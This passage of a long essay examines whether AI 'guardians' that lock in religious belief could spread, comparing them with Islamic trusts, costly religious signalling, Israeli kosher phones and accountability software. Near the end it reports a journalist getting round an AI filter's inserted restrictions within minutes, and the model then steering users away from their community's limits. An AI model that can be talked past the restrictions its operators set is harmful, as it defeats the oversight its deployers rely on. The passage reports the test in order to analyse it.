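Two successors reached similar conclusions with corrected data. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021) still found that the largest increases in social complexity came before Big Gods. *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) found that war between groups, supported by the availability of resources, played a major part in the rise of both large societies and moralizing religions. In their reply to critics, *Big Gods and big science* (2022), the researchers thought more research was unlikely to change the outcome much. But much the same team did all this work with the same databank, so the successors provide only weak independent confirmation.

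These studies are only loosely relevant to hell, because they cover any belief that supernatural powers punish wrongdoing, including beliefs in gods who punish people only during their lives. Still, they make it risky to say that the doctrine of hell spread because it was good for large societies, which is the kind of explanation Elster warned against. None of the competing explanations involves a planner, so the rejoinder's comparison is sound on this point.

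It holds up less well on speed and permanence. Daniel and Augustine were almost six centuries apart. In 1964 the Second Vatican Council taught that people who don't know the Gospel through no fault of their own can be saved, which is hard to reconcile with the plain words of 1442. The Church kept the doctrine for many centuries, then softened it without repealing anything.

### A trust that nobody could change

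The waqf, or Islamic trust, is a closer match for a commitment that binds people permanently. A Muslim who owned land or buildings would dedicate the income from them forever to a chosen purpose, such as a mosque or a soup kitchen, and name a manager. After that, the property could not be sold, and ordinarily not even the founder could change the purpose.

In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), the economist Timur Kuran traces the earliest of these trusts to about a century after the birth of Islam. The Qur'an doesn't mention them. In Arabia wealth had mostly been goods and animals, but in newly conquered Syria and Iraq it was largely land, which rulers could easily tax or seize. Trusts gave landowners some protection, because rulers hesitated to look impious by taking property with a sacred purpose. Jurists worked out the rules from the 750s on, drawing on older Persian,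 Roman, Byzantine and Jewish models. They justified the rules with sayings attributed to Muhammad, many of them written down long after his death.

Founders hoped for heaven and a good name, but for many the main attraction was safety. A founder could also appoint himself manager on a handsome salary, hire his relatives, and get round the Qur'an's rules on inheritance. In eighteenth-century Turkey, members of the ruling class founded 80 to 90% of the trusts. In return, the trusts usually provided some public service, and only 7% of those in one large study of that period gave nothing to anyone outside the family.

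People seem to have copied the waqf when they had a use for it. Local custom shaped what founders did, which looks like imitation. Between 1800 and 1860, 98% of family trusts in Tripoli, in Lebanon, included daughters among the beneficiaries, compared with 12% in Nablus, in Palestine. But founders also responded to their circumstances. In seventeenth-century Bursa, where officials felt that their property was fairly secure, few of them set up family trusts.

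By the end of the eighteenth century, about 20,000 Ottoman trusts, or waqfs, had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. When Turkey became a republic in 1923, they held three-quarters of its arable land. The founders wanted their own trusts to last, but none was trying to tie up a third of an empire's income. Half a century after Turkey abolished the monarchy, some mosques in Anatolia still ended services with a prayer for the health of the reigning sultan, because their deeds required it. Kuran argues that the trusts' rigid terms slowed the region's economy once technology and trade began to change quickly. In 1789, for example, the manager of a Jerusalem charity founded in 1552 refused to hire a money changer. Kuran (2013) adds in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* that the waqf limited political participation for a millennium.

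The history of the waqf partly supports each side. Every founder knowingly made a permanent commitment, which fits the foresight view. But founders often accepted permanence only to protect their wealth from upcoming taxes, and the effect on the whole society was unintended. AI guardians could spread in a similar way. If a popular church school admitted only children whose families had made their guardian irrevocable, many parents would accept the condition to get a place. The people in a position to object might also have reasons not to, like the Ottoman officials who should have protected the sultan's revenue but had fortunes of their own to shelter.

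In practice, the trusts were less rigid than their deeds. Managers exploited vague wording, documents went missing, and judges sometimes approved sensible changes. When a rich seventeenth-century mosque lost its congregation to emigration, a Palestinian jurist ruled that whether its endowment could go to another mosque was open to interpretation. An AI manager could follow the founder's terms far more exactly. But evading the deeds also helped bring the system down, because it reduced people's respect for the trusts. This loss of respect, along with the trusts' growing reputation for inefficiency, made it easier for governments to confiscate their property.

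Europeans acted against the same danger earlier. English judges were discouraging such perpetual arrangements by the fourteenth century, and a French law of 1560 stopped founders of similar trusts from binding more than two generations of beneficiaries.

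## Spread by competitive signalling

A woman may install a guardian because her neighbour seems happy with one, or because she dreads what the neighbour will say if she doesn't. People who would never have followed a friend's example, including some who dislike the idea, may install one because they fear losing standing. This fear is strongest in close-knit congregations, which are also where practices spread best if people need to see several examples before adopting them.

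### Why groups ask for sacrifices

Religious communities depend on what their members do for one another, such as visiting the sick, teaching the children and singing wholeheartedly at services. People who come only for weddings and free childcare get much of the benefit and give little back, and the minister can't easily tell who they are.

In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the American economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that burdensome rules can strengthen a church. A ban on drinking and dancing is a much bigger sacrifice for someone who only half belongs than for someone who spends every evening at church. Half-hearted people therefore stay away, and those who join have fewer distractions, so they put more into the church. A strict church can then offer its members more than a relaxed one, even though it asks more of them. But Iannaccone thought that some demands do more harm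 than good, and that churches have to adjust them as society changes.

Anthropologists make a similar argument in evolutionary terms. As Sosis and Alcorta explain in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (2003), some gazelles leap in front of predators to show that they are fit enough to escape. A gazelle in poor condition can't do it, so the leap is hard to fake. A long fast can similarly show commitment if uncommitted people wouldn't think it worth the hunger. Believers may get just as hungry, but those who expect to go to heaven for fasting will think it worthwhile. Sosis and Alcorta add that this kind of signalling can become an arms race, as each signaller tries to outdo the others.

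Sacrifices also persuade onlookers, as Henrich argued of martyrs, because learners, especially children, give less weight to what people say than to actions people would take only if they meant it. So a deacon who lets an AI guard his faith for life may impress the other deacons and also persuade their children.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Communes are a good test because they depend on shared work and collapse if too many members shirk. Sosis and Bressler recorded what each commune demanded of its members, such as giving up meat or tobacco, wearing plain clothes or remaining celibate. Religious communes demanded more than twice as much as secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer. Stricter secular communes did not. Sosis later suggested that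 people obey a sacred rule without asking what it is for, whereas a secular commune has to keep justifying its rules.

These correlations don't prove that sacrifice kept the communes going, since a commune that lasts also has more time to accumulate rules. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and controlled for other likely causes. Religion had no significant direct effect on a commune's survival, but size, age and land ownership did matter. They tested religion, not strictness, so the theory could still be right. The spread view could hold even if strict groups don't last longer. It depends on members judging one another by what they give up, and there is better evidence for that.

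### Studying until forty

In the 1990s, ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel studied religious texts full time until they were 40 on average. Berman (2000), in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, asks why fathers did this instead of working when their families lived in poverty. Students could defer military service, but that doesn't explain why they typically kept studying long after they had nothing more to gain from the deferment. Ultra-Orthodox men in other countries, including followers of the same rabbis, rarely studied full time past 25, and studying for so long had no precedent in Jewish history.

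Berman's explanation starts with the help that members of the community give one another. They make interest-free loans, visit everyone who is ill and find everyone a spouse. Such a community attracts people who want the help more than the religion. A man who gives up fifteen years of wages to study shows that he isn't one of them.

State support then made the sacrifice larger. When the government subsidizes study, a year of it is weaker evidence of devotion, so men must study for longer to show the same commitment. Berman (1999) reports in *Subsidized Sacrifice* that the share of ultra-Orthodox men aged 25 to 54 who were not working because they studied full time rose from 41% in 1980 to 60% in 1996. The rise was steepest among Sephardi men, whose families mostly came from Arab countries. Their new political party won large subsidies for its own schools and yeshivas after 1984, and the share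 studying rose from 38% in the early 1980s to 54% in the mid-1990s. Among men of European descent, it rose by about half as much. In 1995, a family with a father in full-time study had an average of 4.5 children at home and lived on about 1,150 dollars a month, 42% of the average income of two-parent Israeli families.

The Sephardi figures show that men studied more when somebody paid them to, but they don't show that rivalry was the reason. The money alone might explain the increase. The comparison with other countries is better evidence that something beyond piety was involved, though Israel also differs from New York in having a draft. Whatever the cause, the process was partly reversible. After Israel cut benefits in the early 2000s, employment among ultra-Orthodox men rose from under 40% to about half over the next decade or so.

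Berman's history of the movement also raises a difficulty for the spread view. Ultra-Orthodoxy began in nineteenth-century Europe, when Jews became freer to work and live among Christians. One of its early leaders, Moses Sofer, coined the slogan "All innovation is prohibited by the Torah!" But the movement he helped start was much stricter than the Judaism of his grandparents. It turned old habits of dress, diet and language into religious duties, and made it hard to eat with less observant relatives. People who competed to be faithful to a tradition therefore changed it while believing they were preserving it.

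Rivalry over AI guardians might have the same effect. If a man has his guardian hold him to the standards of observance he chose in 2030, and his community has become stricter by 2050, he will look lax. Someone who cares about his standing would do better with an assistant that keeps up with the strictest families on his street. He would then have locked in only his deference to those families, like a Catholic whose assistant keeps her faithful to whatever the pope teaches.

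### A veil for the office

Berman's students proved their devotion by staying out of the secular world. A commitment can also let a believer enter that world and keep her reputation at home. In *Veiling* (2013), economist Jean-Paul Carvalho used this idea to explain why so many Muslim women began to cover their hair after the 1970s. He cites an observer in Cairo who wrote in 1969 that almost no women veiled, and another who estimated in 2000 that more than 80% did. At one large Indonesian university, the share of Muslim women students who covered their heads rose from under 3% in the late 1970s to over 60% in 2002. The practice seems to have started among educated city women with jobs, whom most people would have expected to adopt it last.

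In Carvalho's model, a woman who studies or works outside her community will be tempted to break its rules, for instance by drinking. Veiling makes her less likely to break them. One woman in a study he cites said nobody had offered her a drink or drugs since she became a Muslim, so she didn't need the strength to refuse. A veiled woman's family and neighbours know this and worry less about where she goes. Demand for veiling should therefore be highest among women from devout communities who spend their days in secular places.

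In the model, social pressure can also lead women who aren't religious to veil. A fraction *q* of the community has religious values and the rest have secular ones. Members judge forbidden behaviour by their own values, and every woman cares about the average judgement. Suppose religious members dislike the behaviour three times as much as secular members like it. The community then approves of veiling on average once *q* passes a quarter. When *q* passes a half, even women with secular values start to veil, without changing those values, because the disapproval they avoid outweighs the pleasure they give up.

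A guardian could serve a similar purpose for a devout student moving to a big city for university. Her parents might let her go if they knew an assistant would be with her in every conversation. This weakens the objection that people who work among unbelievers can't live behind AI filters. The student could later take such a job and keep the guardian, which might be the reason her family accepted the job. If Carvalho is right about veiling, the first adopters may be people like her rather than families who already live apart from the world.

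He also found that forcing everyone to veil could make a society less religious. Devout parents teach their children religion partly so that they will behave differently from secular children. If all children behave alike, parents have less reason to teach it. The same could happen in a town where every child has a guardian. Parents would teach the faith less themselves, and its survival would depend more on the software.

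But social pressure may account for less veiling than outsiders assume. In *Veiling and the Economic Integration of Muslim Women in France*, Jacquet and Montpetit (2026) adapted Carvalho's model and fitted it to French survey data. A woman's own religiosity accounted for a third of the explained variation in veiling, more than twice as much as the religiosity of her surroundings. They measured those surroundings roughly, using indicators such as the number and size of local mosques and the share of immigrants from North Africa, and rough measures tend to make an influence look smaller than it is. It is also hard to separate a woman's own convictions from those she absorbed from her family. Still, many women in France seem to wear the veil mainly because they believe they should, even though it makes finding a job harder. If guardians also spread through conviction, no one would need foresight,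 but reluctant members would face less pressure.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how far concern for standing could spread the practice. Each member of a congregation has a private level of doubt *d*, distributed evenly across members from 0 (none) to 1 (about to leave). A member who locks in her faith loses *k* × *d*, because the more doubt she has, the more she gives up by losing the chance to act on it. Other members can see whether she has locked in her faith, but not how much she doubts. Her standing is worth *V* × (1 − the doubt they infer).

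Suppose everyone whose doubt is below some level *t* locks in. Their average doubt is *t*/2, and everyone else's is (1 + *t*)/2. The difference is one half whatever *t* is, so locking in raises a person's standing by *V*/2. She locks in if *k* × *d* is no more than *V*/2, so the share who lock in is *V*/(2*k*), or everyone if that is 1 or more.

| With *V* = 8 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
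| Share who lock in | 40% | 100% |
| Doubt others infer in someone who locks in | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Doubt others infer in someone who refuses | 0.7 | 1 |
| Standing of someone who locks in | 6.4 | 4 |
| Standing of someone who refuses | 2.4 | 0 |

Nobody in this model thinks even a year ahead. But when the downside of locking in is small enough, every member does it, including the woman who was about to leave. For her, the benefit only just covers the downside, and she goes along because a lone refuser would look like the worst doubter in the church.

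Most members would have preferred that nobody invented the practice. Before it existed, others would have assumed that everyone had average doubts, which gave each member a standing of 4. When *k* is 4, all of them still have a standing of 4, but they also bear the burden of the practice. When *k* is 10, only the 24% with the fewest doubts are better off than before. The rest have either lost standing by refusing or given up more than they gained by taking part. A congregation could end up with a practice that most of its members privately regret, even though each of them is better off following it than refusing.

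Assuming that doubt is evenly spread keeps the arithmetic simple. If instead most members have few doubts and a handful have many, the penalty for refusing grows as the practice spreads, because those who refuse look increasingly like the members with many doubts. Adoption could then jump suddenly from a minority to nearly everyone.

The model treats doubt as fixed, but a guardian's purpose is to reduce it. Suppose that *k* is 10, 40% of members have a guardian, and they decide each year whether to keep it. Then the congregation loses interest and *V* falls from 8 to 4. If doubts haven't changed, half of the users give up their guardians. But if the guardians have halved their users' doubts, the most doubtful user has a *d* of only 0.2, and keeping her guardian costs her 2. Users now have an average doubt of 0.1 and everyone else 0.7, so her guardian is still worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to her in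 standing, and no one gives theirs up. Rivalry might therefore lead people to adopt guardians, and the reduction in their doubts might keep them using guardians after the rivalry has faded. This wouldn't happen if guardians can't reduce doubt for long, which the short experiments on AI persuasion don't rule out.

### When silence looks like guilt

Reluctant members can also feel pressure before anyone commits to anything. Suppose that an AI assistant can issue a certificate showing how much its user doubted in the past year. The certificate is free, impossible to forge and optional to show. The ten members of a prayer group each have a different doubt score, from 1 to 10. While nobody shows a certificate, the others assume that each member has the average score, 5.5. Members 1 to 5 therefore gain by showing theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent members rises to 8, which gives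 members 6 and 7 a reason to show theirs too. Member 8 then does the same, followed by member 9. Only member 10 stays silent, and the others can infer that this member has the most doubt.

Economists call this unravelling. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if sellers can prove how good their products are, and buyers assume the worst of any seller who says nothing, all but the worst seller will provide that proof. The legal scholar Scott Peppet applied the argument to personal information in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). One of his examples is a car insurer that gives a discount to drivers who let it monitor them. Careful drivers accept first, and eventually any driver who declines looks reckless. Peppet pointed out that a law requiring people's consent does little to protect them here, because everyone consents.

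In experiments, unravelling often stops partway. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) gave one player a secret number to reveal or hide, and asked another player to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players usually revealed high numbers and often hid lower ones, and hiding them raised their earnings because many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann (2015) let people in the role of workers pay to reveal how productive they were. Fewer did so than the theory predicts, and fewer still when the researchers described the information as being about health.

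Shoppers may be just as trusting. Before American law required nutrition labels, most makers of low-fat salad dressings printed the fat content, but most makers of the fattiest ones didn't. Alan Mathios (2000) found that the fattiest dressings lost market share once the labels became compulsory. Buyers therefore can't have been assuming the worst about dressings that didn't list their fat content.

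Members of a congregation watch one another for decades, so they have plenty of time to learn what silence usually means. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, guessers trusted silence too much mainly when they didn't get repeated feedback. But people treat religious doubt as at least as private as their health, and asking to see a friend's certificate could look rude. Unravelling would probably go furthest where somebody has a right to ask, such as a school's admissions office or the parents of a prospective spouse.

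Competitive signalling also depends on whether members can prove what they claim about themselves. Secret ballots protect voters from bribery and threats because voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. If an assistant could not certify its user's doubts or settings to anyone else, members would have much less to disclose, and others could infer less from their silence.

### Whether the signal would work

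Nobody else sees the instruction a believer gives her phone at home, so anybody can claim to have given it. If nobody can check, the woman in the worked example gains no standing by locking in her values, and the practice spreads only through personal conviction and friends' examples. The spread view therefore requires a way to verify such instructions, so it depends heavily on what companies decide to build.

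Some of the checking would be easy. A school could ask to see the settings, and some believers already use accountability software that reports their browsing to a friend. AI might also make checking less embarrassing. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* analyses computer agents that can inspect one another and reveal private information only on certain conditions. Before an engagement, for example, two families' assistants might compare settings, each revealing its own only if the other did too. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has tried this with guardians.

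Private devotion can also support public signals. Religions often require prayers that nobody else sees, which is odd if rituals exist to impress other members. *Why aren't we all hutterites* (Sosis, 2003) offers a model of why groups might do this. If private ritual strengthens belief, public sacrifices feel less burdensome, and members keep making them. On that reasoning, a church might encourage guardians that nobody can verify, because their users would attend services more often and give more.

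Giving the instruction can separate devout people from the rest, even though it takes only ten seconds, because it is a promise never to leave. A believer with no doubts loses nothing by making that promise, while one who is close to leaving loses a great deal, so the devout are more willing to make it. That difference disappears only if people think they can cancel whenever they like, and then nearly everyone will give the instruction.

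Once everyone has a guardian, going without one still looks bad, even though having one no longer proves anything. Flag lapel pins worked this way in American politics after the attacks of September 2001. Wearing one showed very little, yet Barack Obama faced criticism for not wearing one when he ran for president. Unlike a pin, a guardian might change its user's opinions, even if the user installed it only to avoid gossip. Members who still want to stand out would need something more demanding, and the obvious next step is a guardian they can't switch off. Competition could thus lead some people to turn a standing instruction into an irrevocable commitment.

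People may also cheat. A teenager can keep a second phone, and an elder can ask his assistant to report perfect devotion. Berman's students risked losing their deferments from military service if they worked even part time. Yet a government commission reported that 40% of the students investigated on suspicion of breaking the rules had done so, while the army put it at 20%, though the share among all students was presumably lower. A similar proportion of fake users would hardly slow the spread of guardians, because each would look like another adopter and add to the pressure on everyone else. But their beliefs would not be locked in, so counts of users would overstate how many people's values had become fixed, perhaps by a lot in the strictest communities, where people have the most to lose by admitting doubt.

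A group that keeps raising its demands will also lose members. According to Berman, European Jewish communities that tightened their rules in the nineteenth century in effect told members to accept more restrictions or leave. Many left for Reform Judaism, which required much less time, or gave up religion altogether. A church that made guardians compulsory might likewise lose its doubters within a few years.

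The departures would leave the remaining congregation more committed and less tolerant of anyone who refused. If 1,000 members have doubts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the 400 most doubtful leave, the average doubt falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though no one has become more devout. So rising demands tend to produce a smaller group with a stronger hold on its members. That fits the foresight view's estimate that few people would be locked in, but it fits less well with the view's claim that those few must be thinking about the singularity. How much the group shrinks depends largely on how attractive life outside it is. A member who relies on her church for loans, childcare and a husband will put up with much more before she leaves.

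### Loyalty in politics

People can also compete for standing without religion. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. His main examples included communist Eastern Europe, where many people publicly supported governments they disliked. Carvalho cites Kuran's work when discussing secular women who veil to satisfy their neighbours.

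Kuran also explained why this kind of conformity can collapse without warning. Imagine ten citizens who dislike the government to varying degrees. The boldest will protest alone. Two others will join once they see two people protesting, and the next six will join one by one as the number of protesters reaches three, four, and so on up to eight. The last will never protest. At first only the boldest protests, and the government looks secure. Now suppose that one of the two becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one protester. He joins the first, which brings out the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and the government falls.

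Such a collapse needs people who privately disagree. If an assistant had turned the citizen who was waiting for three protesters into a sincere supporter, the protest would have stopped growing at three. Regimes have always been able to force people to show support, but they have found it much harder to change what people believe. A guardian that people install for show and that then changes their beliefs would remove the hidden dissent that has ended many public orthodoxies. This is a strong reason to expect signalling to have more lasting effects with AI than before, provided that assistants can change private beliefs.

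Governments and parties create the pressure through loyalty tests. In 1950, the University of California dismissed 31 academics for refusing to sign an anti-communist oath, though it did not accuse them of being communists. Many colleagues who disliked the oath had signed it because refusing was enough to lose their jobs. In 2019, the Chinese Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo, a phone app that awards points for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. Some workplaces set quotas and ranked their staff by score, and programmers soon wrote scripts to collect the points automatically. The app measured attention, and its scores did not show whether users agreed with what they read. To find that out, an official would have to look at something like a private conversation with an AI assistant.

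Politicians in democracies also compete in this way. By 2012, nearly every Republican in the United States Congress had signed a pledge to oppose tax increases. A candidate who refused risked losing to a rival who had signed. The pledge had no expiry date, but few signers were probably thinking about tax rates in the next century. Several publicly dropped it during a budget crisis at the end of that year. They could do so because the pledge put only their reputations at stake and did not stop them from changing their minds.

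Sosis and Bressler found that sacrifice didn't seem to help secular communes last, so in political movements it may make members compete without holding the group together. Parties also change their minds more abruptly than most churches. In the late 1930s, Western communists proved their loyalty by denouncing fascism. After the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, they had to oppose the war against Germany, and after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, they had to support it. A party member whose assistant had locked in the beliefs of 1938 would have been in trouble by the end of 1939. Ambitious members would want an assistant that kept them faithful to the current party line.

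## Phones, filters and religious chatbots as test cases

The AI guardians in dispute don't exist yet, but believers have used other technology to protect their faith for more than twenty years. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews carry phones that can't reach the internet, some evangelical Christians install software that shows a friend what they view online, and several companies sell chatbots that answer according to a creed. The spread of these products is the closest evidence of how AI guardians might spread.

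### A phone with its own prefix

In 2002, Israeli phone companies began selling content that rabbis found deeply offensive. Dei'ah veDibur's *Chareidi Customers Switch to Kosher Cell Phone Plans* (2002) reports that thousands of ultra-Orthodox customers moved within weeks to plans that rabbis had endorsed.

A few years later, leading rabbis set up a committee on communications. According to Dei'ah veDibur, a news site for ultra-Orthodox readers, its members first told religious newspapers to stop running phone companies' advertisements. They then consulted dozens of technical experts and lawyers and negotiated with all the companies. Only MIRS was willing to meet their demands, and it began selling a "kosher" phone that could only make calls. The phones carried a seal, and their numbers all began with the same digits. Senior rabbis ruled that anyone who needed a mobile phone could own only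 this kind.

Two larger companies, Cellcom and Pele-Phone, soon won the committee's approval too, as Globes reported in *Cellcom, Pele-Phone to market “kosher” cellphones*. A third, Partner, had refused to cooperate but gave in once its rivals were selling kosher phones, according to Kalian's *Partner to provide kosher cell phones*.

The kosher phone spread from the top down, but ordinary people could then enforce the ruling because a number's prefix showed whether the phone was kosher. The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis* reports that parents without an approved number couldn't enrol their children in school. A man with an unapproved phone didn't count towards the ten needed for public prayer, and matchmakers avoided the children of smartphone users. Vigilantes wrecked shops that sold smartphones. The committee also blocked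 calls to some helplines for abused women and to organisations that help people leave the community.

By 2024 the committee oversaw about 600,000 users, according to the Jerusalem Post. Figures in Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* imply that Israel has roughly 620,000 ultra-Orthodox adults. That is almost one kosher phone per adult, though some of the phones belong to teenagers.

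Kosher phone users can switch to an unrestricted phone whenever they like, but it is hard to do so discreetly. In 2022, Israel's communications minister adopted rules that would have let them keep their number when they switched, which infuriated rabbis. In July 2024, parliament passed a law that takes the number away from anyone who switches, so all their contacts find out. In the terms used for AI guardians, the kosher phone is still a standing instruction, but politicians have made it harder to withdraw.

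### From a ban to a filter

In May 2012, more than 40,000 ultra-Orthodox men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. All the speakers said that Jewish law forbids browsing without a filter, according to Jewish Journal's *Haredim fill N.Y. baseball stadium to decry error of Internet’s ways* (2012). Allowing filtered browsing was a compromise. The leaders had originally wanted a total ban but soon realised it was impossible, the anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* Many of the men in the stadium were carrying iPhones and BlackBerrys, The Forward reported in *Packing the Ballpark To Rail Against Web’s Dangers*.

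Schools did much of the enforcing. In 2015, a yeshiva in Kiryas Joel, an ultra-Orthodox village in New York State, refused to admit children until both parents had returned a form about their devices. The Forward's *Hasidic Village Makes Parents Choose Smartphone or Children's Education* lists the rules, which let men use a filtered smartphone if their business required one and let women use only a basic phone. Parents had to describe every device they owned and sign a statement that they had no others, according to JTA. The Forward's *Orthodox School Makes Home Internet Filters Mandatory* describes another school that required filters on siblings' devices as well. Few families can do without a school, so parents couldn't simply ignore these demands.

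There are also signs of rivalry over strictness. The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives* describes how two companies released kosher smartphones in Israel, and more prestigious rabbis backed the phone that could do less. *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body* (Green, 2022) reports that a leading rabbi set up a competing phone committee in 2022 because one Hasidic group controlled the old one.

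Despite all this, the share of ultra-Orthodox Israelis who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69% in the latest figures from Cahaner and Malach. Most of them had to work, bank and deal with the government. The rabbis did influence how people used the internet. Regev and Miletzky (2026) found in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* that email was the most common use and that only 14% took part in social networks or discussion groups. But even when nearly everyone in a community has the approved phone, most of what it was meant to keep out still gets in.

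### Two phones

Regev and Miletzky report that many Israeli schools require parents to declare that they have no computer at home, yet 64% of ultra-Orthodox families own one, up from 53% in 2014. Unless nearly all of those families use other schools, some parents are knowingly signing false declarations.

The best-known trick is to carry a second phone. An estate agent told The Times of Israel that he revered his rabbis but couldn't do his job without a smartphone. In August 2026, the president of Israel's Supreme Court remarked that a very significant share of the community reportedly had "one kosher phone for show" and a second, real one. The Yeshiva World's *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026) quotes a commentator who replied that the judge was generalising from a popular joke, and that many people have WhatsApp on a filtered phone that rabbis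 allow. Neither had a count. Regev and Miletzky put WhatsApp use at 39%, which suggests that phones with more than basic functions are common but doesn't show how many are secret.

Enforcers have tried to deter cheating with financial penalties. Yeshivas Chevron, a large religious academy in Jerusalem, gave students approved phones to compete with smartphones disguised as kosher ones. Each student left a cheque for 1,500 shekels, which the academy could cash if he broke the phone's restrictions. In September 2026, students discovered that creating a second user profile removed all the restrictions. According to The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* (2026), they found the loophole while trying to download religious lessons.

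People who cheat still add to the pressure on everyone else, as the yeshiva students who worked in secret did. For example, a man with two phones gives only the kosher number to his children's school, so he appears to comply.

### Rulings on AI

Most leaders of the communities that worked hardest to control phones have so far moved to restrict AI, though these communities might seem the most likely to adopt AI guardians. Twenty-five prominent rabbis banned chatbots in June 2023, as Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* recounts, and several groups have since made their own rules.

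| Group or meeting | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Gur, a Hasidic group | No conversation with AI, even for work; supervised use of tools that only produce output, such as images |
| Karlin-Stolin, a Hasidic group | No independent use by teenagers; adults may look up specific, necessary information |
| Satmar, a Hasidic group | Avoid any device that gives access to AI, and report people who use it |
| Rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey | A day of fasting, and technical steps against AI on kosher phones |

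The Lakewood rabbis met in January 2026 after learning that people could reach chatbots from phones without internet access. Israel's committee can block the phone numbers that connect to them, but Israel National News points out that the United States has no equivalent. Nobody can impose one policy on all ultra-Orthodox groups, either. Byron (2026) notes in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that other ultra-Orthodox groups mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has legitimate uses.

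Some of the rabbis' objections would apply even to a chatbot that never said anything heretical. In the letter quoted by Israel National News, Gur complains that people have found "a new, available and convenient friend" in a non-living thing. One of the Lakewood leaders told Keene that the effort of studying is part of what makes it holy, so a machine that supplies a finished commentary defeats the purpose. An AI guardian is a convenient friend that answers religious questions, so these leaders would have to change their minds to approve of it.

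Ultra-Orthodox rabbis may have to compromise on AI, as they did over the internet. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) reports an informal 2025 survey of ultra-Orthodox Americans by the communication scholar Ruth Tsuria, in which 94% said they used AI at least weekly and two-thirds had asked it about Jewish law. People who answer informal surveys about AI probably use it more than their neighbours. But if anywhere near this many people ignore the bans, rabbis will have a strong reason to offer an approved alternative.

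Something quite close to an assistant told to "keep me faithful" already exists in an early form, but it works badly. A filtering company in Israel says it inserts instructions into AI systems to keep conversations within ultra-Orthodox limits. In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, Spiriton (2026) tested an AI model behind the strictest filter at a public computer centre and got round the restrictions in a few minutes. The AI then encouraged an imaginary student who thought he might be gay to rely less on his community, and gave another the contact details he would need to join the army.

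Spiriton was trying to break the filter, which a doubting believer might do but a contented one wouldn't. People also remove filters for practical reasons. A man in a strict community told Spiriton that friends had uninstalled their filters because the filters made AI useless for work. Ordinary chatbots are already helping some people leave such communities. Malki, a 21-year-old from a closed Hasidic community, had been too frightened to contact the organisations that help people like her. She asked an AI about jobs, love and how to tell her parents, and said she couldn't imagine having left without it.

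### Software that tells a friend

Accountability software lets people see what a filter would try to block, but reports it to someone else. The best-known example is Covenant Eyes, which Ron DeHaas started in Michigan in March 2000 to help people avoid pornography. DeHaas thought filters didn't work and that a teenage boy would treat one as a challenge. "I wanted a report," he says in The Baptist Paper's *How helpful is accountability software for those struggling with porn addiction*.

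A Covenant Eyes user installs the app and names a friend, spouse or pastor as an "ally". The app takes at least one screenshot a minute, and AI checks the images for pornography. The ally receives blurred copies, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Use of App to Monitor Accused People and Their Families Raises Concerns* (2023). Users can quit, but Covenant Eyes explained in an older description of its software that removing it required a password from the company and that every partner would be notified. On an iPhone, the app monitors only what happens in a web browser, according to the company's *Porn Is a Human Problem*.

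Of the three cases, this is the closest to a believer's request to an assistant. The user asks for help against a future self she doesn't trust, and her ally finds out if she stops. She only needs to think about her own habits.

Churches have done much of the app's marketing. The company tells pastors on its website that members of their ministry are watching pornography, according to Roll Call's *Christians turn to artificial intelligence to stop porn use* (2019), and Families of Parishes, a Catholic network, recommends the app to its members. A Brooklyn yeshiva went further and asked families to install a similar program, WebChaver, explaining that "we cannot trust ourselves", as The Forward reports in *Brooklyn Yeshiva Plays Big Brother*.

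A recommendation from a church leader can be hard to refuse. In 2022, a former member of Gracepoint, an evangelical church, told WIRED that a leader asked him to install Covenant Eyes shortly after he came out as gay, then sent him accusing emails about things he had looked at. After such complaints, critics began to call such apps "shameware". ChurchLeaders' *Porn Accountability Platform Covenant Eyes Responds To Accusations of Violating Privacy* covers the company's reply. Courts in at least five American states have also made people use Covenant Eyes while on parole or awaiting trial, so a tool for voluntary self-control is also used to control others.

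DeHaas believes accountability works, and cites a survey by the pollster George Barna that compared 517 long-time users with other people. But people who found the app useless or humiliating would mostly have stopped using it, so long-time users are a favourable sample.

Covenant Eyes says it has had about 1.7 million users over more than 25 years. Even if all of them were American adults who still used it, they would be only about 1% of the country's Christian adults. Rival apps would raise the total somewhat. The price of 18 dollars a month may put some people off, but the more important difference from the kosher phone is probably that nobody outside a small circle knows who has the software. Installing it also amounts to admitting a problem, whereas a kosher phone suggests that its owner doesn't have one. If guardians carried the same stigma because people saw them as a remedy for doubt,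 rivalry over devotion might discourage people from using them.

### Chatbots with a creed

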